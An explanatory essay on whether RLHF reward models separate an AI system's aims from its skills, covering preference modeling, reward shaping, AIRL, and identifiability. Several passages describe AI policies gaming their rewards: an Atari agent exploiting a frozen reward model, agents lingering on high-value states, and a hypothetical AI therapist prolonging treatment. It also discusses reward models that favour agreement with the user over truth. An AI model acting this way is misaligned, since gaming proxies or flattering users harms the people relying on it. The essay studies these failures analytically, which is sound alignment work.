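# Does an explicit reward model separate what an AI system aims at from what it can do?

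## What a reward model is and what it is supposed to separate

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts according to a policy, a function that takes a situation and assigns a probability to each possible action. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a piece of text. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, with better outcomes scoring higher, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward outcomes more likely.

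Take a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of a room, the possible actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward could be minus the distance from 20 degrees, computed once a minute. Nothing in that reward mentions when to switch the heater. The training algorithm has to find a good switching pattern by trial and error. In the notation of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it looks for the policy that solves

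$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

A designer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for "answer this question helpfully". Developers of language models therefore collect human judgements of answers and fit a function to them. This function, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The developers then train a policy to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

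The system has two learned parts, a reward model and a policy, where a simpler method might have produced one. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, the reward model contains what the system aims at and the policy contains the skill, so people can inspect and correct the aim without having to understand the skill.

"Aim" and "objective" can refer to at least three things: what the designers want, what the reward expresses, and what the trained policy in fact pursues. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) separates the first two with an example in which Alice has a task in mind for Bob and writes a reward function to convey it to him. The paper suggests treating reward only as a way to express a task that has already been chosen. Many researchers assume that a reward can always express the task. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, which says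 that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximization of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's dogmas. The separation argument also requires that the trained policy end up pursuing what the reward expresses.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. It starts with a base model, a language model trained to predict the text in a very large collection. In the first phase, developers fine-tune this model on good example answers. In the second, they have the fine-tuned model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. In the third, they train the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning, using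 the reward model's scores as the reward.

People are asked to compare answers rather than score them because they are poor at giving scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reports that humans who give numerical rewards generally train systems badly, often because their numbers drift with what the policy is doing. Picking the better of two answers is easier. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives a typical example, in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first answer.

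To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer $y_1$ the score $r(x, y_1)$ and answer $y_2$ the score $r(x, y_2)$ for the same prompt $x$, then the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

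where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Suppose the Rayleigh answer scores 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose the Rayleigh answer.

Training adjusts the scores to fit recorded choices. For each choice, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.20 if the annotator chose the Rayleigh answer and about 1.70 if the annotator chose the other. Gradient descent changes the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over many thousands of such pairs.

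The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy in the third phase. Someone trying to read an objective off a reward model therefore cannot interpret a score of 2.0 on its own or compare it with a 2.0 on another prompt.

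The method also makes cruder simplifications. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". Human preferences shift with context, with how the options are displayed on a screen, and over the course of a long labelling session. In the textbook's chapter on preferences, Lambert writes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into a single number.

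In the most common design, the reward model is a language model with an extra layer on top that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often start the reward model from the same fine-tuned language model as the policy. The two networks may therefore be nearly identical at the beginning of the third phase, except that the reward model's final layer produces a score instead of text.

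In the third phase the reward model stands in for the environment. The thermostat's reward came from the room. Here the policy receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets one score for the whole of it. Developers do not simply maximize that score. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

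The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the fine-tuned language model from before this phase. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from the new policy, so it grows as the new policy gives more probability to answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

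The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers the old policy wrote, and its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert says that when optimization runs too far, the model may repeat text, suddenly switch languages, or produce mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer. As of 2026, most RLHF implementations use this kind of penalty. When the reward comes from an automatic check, as it can in mathematics and programming, the training loop is much the same, but Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the best practices for restraining it differ.

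The penalized objective has an exact solution, and it matters for the separation argument. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra turn the objective for that prompt into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale.

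Assume the two answers about the sky are the only possible ones. If the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the new policy gives the Rayleigh answer a probability of 0.82 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.95 when $\beta = 0.5$. But if the reference policy gives the Rayleigh answer a probability of only 0.1, the new policy raises it to just 0.33 when $\beta = 1$. An answer to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its score.

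The formula cleanly separates what the model can do from what it aims at. The factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ represents what the language model can already write, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ represents what people want more of. But the formula describes only the optimum, which developers approach by training a neural network for a finite number of steps with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization). The formula doesn't describe what the network comes to represent along the way, or how it behaves on prompts unlike those in training.

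### The argument for separation

The idea that a reward function is a good way to represent an objective is older than RLHF. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer the reward function a skilled performer is maximizing by observing the performer's behavior. They did so partly because they considered the reward function, more than the policy, to be the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

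For example, a policy for driving across a city contains a huge number of responses to particular roads, lights and other cars. A reward for driving might be a short list: arrive soon, stop at red lights, keep off the pavement, never hit a pedestrian. If the council closes a bridge, a policy that relied on it fails, but the list still describes good driving, and it could also apply to a different driver or car.

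In Ng and Russell's paper, a person could also read the reward directly, because it was either a table with one entry per state or a weighted sum of features that a designer had picked, such as a car's average speed. Ng and Russell already knew of one difficulty, which is that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. One of these is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good.

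Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, carried the idea over to deep neural networks and to the problem of building systems that do what their users intend. Their proposal was to learn a reward model from user feedback and to train a policy on it with reinforcement learning. They describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?", what to achieve from how to achieve it. Then comes the sentence on which much of the later discussion turns: "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for". (Their "agent" is the policy together with its training.)

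They expected several practical benefits. Users would not have to give feedback on every action, which matters when a system needs weeks of play to learn one video game. Users would only have to judge outcomes, and the training algorithm would work out which actions had led to them. Developers could use the same reward model with a more capable learner. They could also check separately whether the reward model and the policy were right.

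That last benefit is the one that bears on safety. They illustrate it with results from nine Atari games, where researchers compared a reward learned from human preferences with the game's true score. The two agreed well in some games, such as Beamrider and Q\*bert, and badly in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. This comparison evaluates the reward model separately from the policy's skill. It was possible because Atari games have an official score. Most tasks of interest don't, so researchers have to check the reward model against new human feedback instead.

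Leike and colleagues infer that a reward model "should be easier to interpret and debug than the policy" from the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They draw an analogy with a problem in computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. If evaluating behaviour is similar, a reward model can check it without having the skill needed to produce it. This was a conjecture in 2018, and in the same paper they call deep neural networks "mostly black boxes".

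Leike and colleagues also give a short proof that a correct reward exists in principle. Let $H$ be the set of all acceptable histories of action and observation. If $H$ is not empty, define a reward that is given every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to $H$. Any optimal policy for this reward then behaves acceptably. The proof is sound, but its use is limited because this reward is a complete catalogue of good behaviour and may be neither succinct nor readable. They state that success is not guaranteed and list what remains open in practice: whether a reward model is large enough to represent such a function, can learn it from a realistic amount of data, and generalizes correctly, and whether the trained policy behaves as the reward prescribes.

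### Four claims

The argument runs together several claims, and a system could satisfy some of them while failing others:

- (a) The reward model holds the objective and not the competence.
- (b) People can read the objective in the reward model.
- (c) The policy pursues the objective that the reward model expresses.
- (d) Changing the reward model changes the system, in the way that the people who made the change intended.

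Even if claim (a) holds and the reward model contains only an objective, claims (b) and (c) could each fail without the other. Claim (b) fails if nobody can interpret the reward model's numbers, though the policy might still faithfully pursue the objective they encode. Claim (c) fails if the policy has picked up some other goal that happened to earn high scores in training. The reward model could still be perfectly legible in that case, and reading it would give false reassurance about what the policy aims at.

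Claim (d) is not guaranteed, because in the usual pipeline the reward model plays no part in the system after training. The policy answers users from its own weights, so editing the reward model has no effect until someone retrains the policy, and the effect then depends on how much the new training changes the policy. Claim (d) can hold without claim (b), since developers can collect new comparisons, refit a reward model they do not understand, and retrain the policy.

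Leike and colleagues call the weak point in claim (c) the reward-result gap. This is the difference between the reward model and the reward function the policy seems to be maximizing, which is the one a perfect version of Ng and Russell's method would recover from the policy's behaviour. There can be a gap even when the reward model is correct, because the rewards may be too sparse, training may stall, the policy may never have tried the better course of action, or it may face situations that were not in its training.

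A reward-result gap differs from the more familiar reward hacking, where the policy finds a loophole in the reward, because there may be no fault in the reward model to find. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari case of reward hacking in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The score from the reward model kept rising while the true game score plummeted. The policy did what the reward model rewarded, so the fault lay in the reward model, where a person could in principle find and repair it.

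They write that closing the gap might, depending on its cause, require developers to tailor the reward model to the policy's particular shortcomings, for instance by making it steer the policy away from unsafe states, instead of having it capture only what people want. Such a reward model would partly state the objective and partly help train one particular policy. It might bring that policy closer to the intended behaviour, but it would make the objective harder to read and to reuse with a different policy.

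Critics of the separation argument make two main objections. The first is that objective and competence are not separate in the networks developers actually train. A reward model that can distinguish a sound explanation of the sky from an empty one must encode some facts about light, and it gets them from the language model it was built from. The objective also isn't confined to the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to train a language model directly on comparisons. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization, has no separate reward model and leaves the reward implicit in the policy's own probabilities. This objection challenges claim (a). It also weakens claim (b), because a reward model that is itself a large language model may be no easier to interpret than the policy.

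The other objection to claim (c), which also applies to claim (d), is that reward is not the optimization target of a trained policy. On this view, the training algorithm uses the reward to change the policy's weights, but the resulting policy need not represent the reward or try to obtain it. Someone who understood a reward model completely would then know which behaviour training had strengthened, but would still have to find out what the policy pursues.

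## When a reward can be split from the skill of obtaining it

Claim (a) is that the reward model holds the objective and not the competence. For small, fully specified environments, this claim has a precise meaning, and researchers have worked out conditions under which it is true. The test is whether a learned reward still leads to the right behaviour when actions start to have different effects. It should if it contains only an objective, but any knowledge it also contains of how to reach that objective may be out of date.

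### Value, Q-function and advantage

Reinforcement learning has three standard quantities that combine a reward with knowledge of how to obtain it. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from that state onwards. The Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected total if the system first takes action $a$, good or bad, and follows the best policy afterwards. When the reward depends only on the state,

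$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V^*(s')\big], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $T$ is the environment's dynamics, which give the probability of each next state $s'$. The advantage is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, and its size is the reward the system loses by choosing that action.

Suppose a system starts in state A and can go left to a goal, where the reward is 1, or right to a dead end, where the reward is 0. The episode then ends. With $\gamma = 1$, the goal has a value of 1 and the dead end a value of 0, so the Q-function at A is 1 for left and 0 for right. State A has a value of 1 because the best policy goes left. The advantage is therefore 0 for left and −1 for right.

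A system that has only the reward must still find out where each action leads. A system that has the Q-function or the advantage can just compare two numbers and go left, because whoever computed the numbers has already done the planning. (This is also why some methods can use a softened Q-function in place of a reward model.)

### Rewards that contain a route

Designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, so that a learner gets some signal before it first reaches the goal. These rewards can badly misdirect the learner. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving closer to a goal. The cyclist learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without reaching it.

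Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward with

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy stays the same because the extra terms along any path add up to an amount that depends only on where the system starts. Each later state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and with the discounting these cancel. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided the potential counts as zero once the episode is over, and no choice of actions can change that amount. With such a shaping term, the cyclist would lose on the way out whatever it had gained on the way in. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can alter the best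 policy in some environment.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose reward is shaped by a potential makes the same updates as a learner with the plain reward whose initial Q-values already include that potential. A designer can put the same know-how into either the reward or the initial Q-values and training will proceed in the same way, so a reward function can literally contain competence.

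The advantage is itself a shaped reward, with the value function as the potential. In the example, the shaped reward is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ for going left and $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ for going right, which are the two advantages. The course chapter *Reward Shaping* shows that shaping lowers the value and the Q-function of a state by the same amount, so the shaped rewards from all potentials have the same advantage. This makes it hard to recover the original reward from behaviour, because an observer who sees only the best policy in one environment cannot tell that reward from its shaped versions.

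If the effects of the two actions are swapped, left leads to the dead end and right to the goal. The reward on states is still 1 at the goal and 0 at the dead end, so a policy trained on it learns to go right. A policy trained on the old advantage still goes left, because the advantage gives 0 to left and −1 to right wherever those actions lead. Both rewards led to the same policy in the original environment, but only the reward on states specifies the aim separately from the route to it.

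It matters here that the advantage scores actions rather than destinations. The same shaped reward still works after the swap if it is defined by destination, with 0 for moving from A to the goal and −1 for moving from A to the dead end. This is because the cancellation argument doesn't depend on the dynamics. But the original environment provides no data on "left, arriving at the dead end", because that never happened there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this problem is general. For any true reward, and any values chosen for the state-action pairs whose effects later change, there is a reward with those values that can't be distinguished from the true one in the training environment. For rewards on states and actions, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that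 generalizing to new environments requires knowing the reward up to a constant, not just up to shaping.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) defined this formally in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learned reward $r'$ is disentangled with respect to a true reward $r$ and a set of dynamics if $r'$ and $r$ have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. In the example, the reward on states is disentangled with respect to the original and swapped dynamics, but the advantage is not.

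They prove two theorems about it. One gives a sufficient condition. Suppose the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the learned reward yields the optimal policy in the training environment, and that environment meets what they call the decomposability condition. Then the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant, and it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to another state. The left-right example fails this condition because no state leads back to A. A learning algorithm could therefore give A any score without contradicting the demonstrations. This would do no harm until someone built an environment in which the system could stay in A, where a high score would give it a reason never to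 leave.

The other theorem states the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. The proof uses a loop in which, from a central state, action $a$ leads to a state that gives +1 on the way back, and action $b$ leads to one that gives −1. An equivalent reward gives +1 for choosing $a$ and −1 for choosing $b$. If the two actions then swap destinations, a policy trained on the equivalent reward keeps choosing $a$ and gets −1 on every lap. This shows that a reward can't depend on the action. But Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state, and there it seems too strong, since adding a potential written in terms of the next state leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics.

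Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns a reward from expert demonstrations and tries to separate the two ingredients as it goes. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given step came from the expert or from the policy. The discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

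Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish expert steps from policy steps, and then the policy trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log \pi$. If training works perfectly, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. At that point $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which in this setting is the expert's advantage.

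So $f$ as a whole is the kind of entangled reward that failed in the swap. The algorithm gets around this by dividing $f$ into a term $g$, which depends only on the current state, and terms in $h$, which have exactly the form of a shaping potential. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ becomes the true reward up to a constant, and $h$ the value function up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic and meets the decomposability condition and the true reward depends only on the state. The developer then keeps $g$, which represents the aim, for use elsewhere and discards $h$, which represents the skill.

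### The transfer tests

The first test of AIRL used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, in which acting from one particular state always earned a reward of 1. The algorithm recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but it learned a shaped version when the reward could also depend on the action.

Two harder tests changed the environment between learning the reward and using it. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go round on the left during the demonstrations, but it had to go round on the right in the test. In the second, the demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. In both, they learned a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one.

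They compared AIRL with two other methods. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. GAIL imitates the expert without recovering a reward, so they transferred its policy instead. They also trained a policy on the true reward as an upper reference. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the researchers carried over | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
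|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the AIRL reward that depended only on states did almost as well as the true reward. When the AIRL reward could also depend on actions, it did about as badly as the copied policy, because it too favoured the path that the new wall blocked. The ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas in the demonstrations it ran sideways. The ant with the transferred GAIL policy did not move forwards at all.

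These results support the theory, but the ant's score of 130.3 is only about two fifths of the score obtained with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states also isn't enough by itself, since GAN-GCL, which had trouble learning even the original tasks, gained nothing from it. The restriction can also lower performance. In imitation tests where the environment stayed the same, AIRL scored 1839.8 on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a reward on states only. One possible reason is that the true reward in that task also depends on the actions, in which case no reward on states alone could express it.

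The reward term $g$ in the maze and ant tests was also a linear function, and only the shaping term $h$ was a neural network. The experiments show a clean separation, but for a reward much simpler than those developers now fit to human judgements of text.

### Later doubts about the conditions

Other researchers had trouble reproducing good transfer with AIRL, and some blamed the decomposability condition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample with three states. One of the states leads to all three with equal probability, and the other two are traps that lead only to themselves. All three states are linked, so the environment meets the condition, but AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward from it. They propose a different condition. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal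 policy, $I$ the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. Then

$$\mathrm{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

should hold, with the discount factor close to 1. The two traps bring the rank down to 1 when it should be 2.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the training algorithm affects the recovered reward. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for acting unpredictably. They show that when AIRL uses it, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, and hence on the old dynamics. They recommend using PPO to recover the reward and soft actor-critic to train in the new environment.

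Nobody can check the rank condition directly when the dynamics are unknown. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this hardly matters in large environments. They treat the transition matrix as random, favoring no pattern in advance, and prove that the condition then holds with high probability as the number of states grows. They therefore attribute poor transfer to the training algorithm rather than to AIRL's design. But real environments are not much like random matrices, because they contain traps, one-way doors and events that nobody controls.

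Neither condition is enough when some events are outside the system's control. Suppose a robot chooses each hour between a workshop and a storeroom, and whichever it chooses, there is a one-in-three chance that it spends the hour in a power cut instead. The true reward is 1 in the workshop and 0 otherwise. A second reward is the same except that it adds 5 for a power cut. Both rewards have the same best policy, because the robot's choices don't affect how often the power fails. The example meets both conditions, since all three states are linked and the rank is 2. But if someone moves the robot to a building where it can reach the fuse box, the best policy under the second reward is to cut the power. The sufficiency proof by Fu and colleagues assumes that all states reachable from a given state must have the same potential. That follows when each action has only one possible result, but when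 results are random, only the averages have to agree. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports a negative result for environments with variables that the actions can't influence.

Another way to identify a reward, besides restricting its form, is to watch experts in more than one environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that the behavior of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if they act under suitably different dynamics or discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expresses "suitably different" as a rank condition that one can compute. In the left-right example, someone who sees an expert go left before the swap and right after it can rule out a liking for the action "left".

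These results assume experts who are exactly optimal, which people are not. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a learned reward can fit experts' behaviour with only a small error and still be completely wrong about the objective. In its example, two experts satisfy the rank condition and are approximately optimal for a learned reward that is the exact negative of the true one. A policy trained on that reward in a new environment falls about 4.81 short of the best achievable return.

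### How human judgements bring means into the reward

AIRL learns from demonstrations, while the reward models in the usual pipeline learn from human comparisons, which can mix aim and skill in another way. Marklund and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, vegetables are an instrumental goal (a means) and health is her terminal goal (what she wants for its own sake). A reward that scores vegetables highly would then undervalue a healthy ice cream, which would also serve her health.

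Marklund and colleagues show that a standard way of learning rewards can systematically confuse reward with value, which is how promising a situation is. People watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The learning method assumes that they compare the rewards collected within each clip. Suppose that they instead compare the reward so far plus the value of the final state. If two one-step clips begin in the same state, the reward of that state cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two final states. The learning method attributes this difference to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

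Shaping adds the change in potential from one state to the next. Here the system instead collects the full value of a state again at every step it spends there, so the value function isn't a valid shaping term and may not be harmless, even though it looks like a guide to progress.

Their central example has three states. In the waiting state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave has a small chance of reaching a halfway state, where the reward is −1. From there the system can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and then sends it back to waiting. If the chance of leaving is 1 in 100 and the reward at the goal is 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. If we set the value of waiting to 0, the value of the halfway state is about 97 and that of the goal about 99. A policy trained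 with those values as rewards goes to the halfway state and stays there, since it gets about 97 at every step. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

A reward that is mostly correct can fail in the same way. In this example, a blend of 97% true reward and 3% value is enough to make staying halfway the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the failure occurs once the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit. This happens because the system can't often visit the states with high reward, and it can easily remain in a state with high value and low reward. The theorem covers only this environment, and they say their definition of the blend is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

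Some evidence does come from real training, however. Leike and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the true reward poorly in several Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, the player has to climb a ladder and get a key, and then the game ends. Marklund and colleagues point to a video from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in which the learned reward is high when the player moves up the ladder. The trained policy stays on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, the policy moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding and rarely jumps to catch him.

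People may also judge an action by comparing it with the best available one, which amounts to reporting its advantage. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on this case. A reward exactly equal to the advantage preserves the optimal policy, as the shaping theorem implies, but policies trained on an approximate advantage did poorly in experiments. Even the exact advantage would fail as a reward if the dynamics changed, as in the left-right example.

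### A language model that gets one score per answer

Some of these problems disappear when a policy writes one answer, receives one score, and stops. If the whole answer counts as a single action, nothing comes after it, so the Q-function equals the reward, and the advantage differs from the reward only by a term that depends on the prompt. Potential shaping also adds only a term of this kind, which is the harmless ambiguity that Rafailov and colleagues describe. The policy also can't collect a reward repeatedly partway through, since it gets only one score.

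If each word or word fragment counts as an action instead, the state is the text so far, and the dynamics append the new piece. These dynamics never change, so they can't be swapped within the answer. AIRL's guarantee wouldn't apply even if they could change, because each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last piece, and so most states are not linked to each other.

The dynamics that can change are what happens outside the text when someone acts on an answer. Suppose a user asks how to keep a file in a program where one command saves it and another deletes it. Annotators prefer the answer that recommends the first command, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Then an update swaps what the two commands do. A policy trained on the old reward model still recommends the first one, and users lose their files. In this example, the answer is the action and the surviving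 file is the goal. A reward model that scores answers is therefore rewarding actions, and Fu and colleagues show that this kind of reward is vulnerable to changed dynamics.

A developer could instead run the recommended command and check whether the file still exists. That would be a reward on states, and it would still work after the update. This approach works where a computer can observe the outcome. The outcome of medical or legal advice happens in somebody's life, usually much later, so annotators have to judge the text by what they expect it to lead to. Their scores then include their beliefs about what works.

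The problem of lingering comes up again when a system acts over many turns. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on a reward model learned from choices between therapists' transcripts. A common treatment asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. The reward model would probably score a short success highly, because with a good therapist it leads to recovery. But a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the best policy under that reward model might be to produce short successes repeatedly without ever finishing the treatment. Marklund and colleagues concede that a provider who noticed this problem would fix it, but they expect another instrumental goal to take its place.

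A reward model for text could also handle the changed commands if the prompt included the program's new manual. It could use the manual to work out which command now saves the file, and score the answers accordingly. But it would then need to understand manuals and predict what commands do, which is a large part of the skill the policy needs to answer the question.

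## What a reward model inherits from the language model it is built on

Whatever a reward model knows about manuals and commands comes mostly from the language model underneath it. A language model reads text as tokens (words or word fragments) and computes an internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, at each one. Its last layer turns the latest state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers become the probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that has a single output:

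$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the internal state at the end of the prompt and answer, $\theta$ is the set of weights inherited from the base model, and $w$ is a new list of weights, one for each number in the state. The usual base models are Meta's Llama 3 models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that half of the 30 best reward models on a public leaderboard were built on them. In Llama 3.1 8B the state has 4,096 numbers, so $w$ adds 4,096 weights to the roughly eight billion inherited ones.

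Developers then train the network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They can update every weight, or they can freeze the old weights and train small corrections to them, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) that uses fewer computing resources. Either way, training starts from what the base model has learned.

The reward model needs the knowledge it inherits from the language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set for reward models that includes a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees. The right answer is acute. Three wrong answers call the triangle obtuse, and two of them include the claim that 80 is greater than 90. A reward model needs some grasp of what "obtuse" means and which number is larger to reliably pick the right answer.

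### Ignorance and bad values produce the same score

A reward model may score a wrong answer above a correct one because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the error, or because it has that knowledge but gives more weight to something else, such as agreement with the user.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the reward model gives 1.2 to an answer that agrees and 0.7 to an answer that names Canberra. Suppose also that it computes its scores as $a\,p + b\,g$ plus a constant, where $p$ is its internal probability that the answer is correct, $g$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights it gives to truth and agreement. The gap of 0.5 could come from a reward model with $a=1$ and $b=0$ that gives Sydney a probability of 0.75 and Canberra 0.25. That model rewards only truth but has the capital wrong, which a better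 base model might fix. The same gap could come from a reward model with $a=1$ and $b=1.5$ that gives Canberra a probability of 1 and Sydney 0. That model has the capital right but rewards agreement more than truth, so fixing it calls for different training comparisons. Real reward models don't contain such a simple formula, but their scores are ambiguous in the same way.

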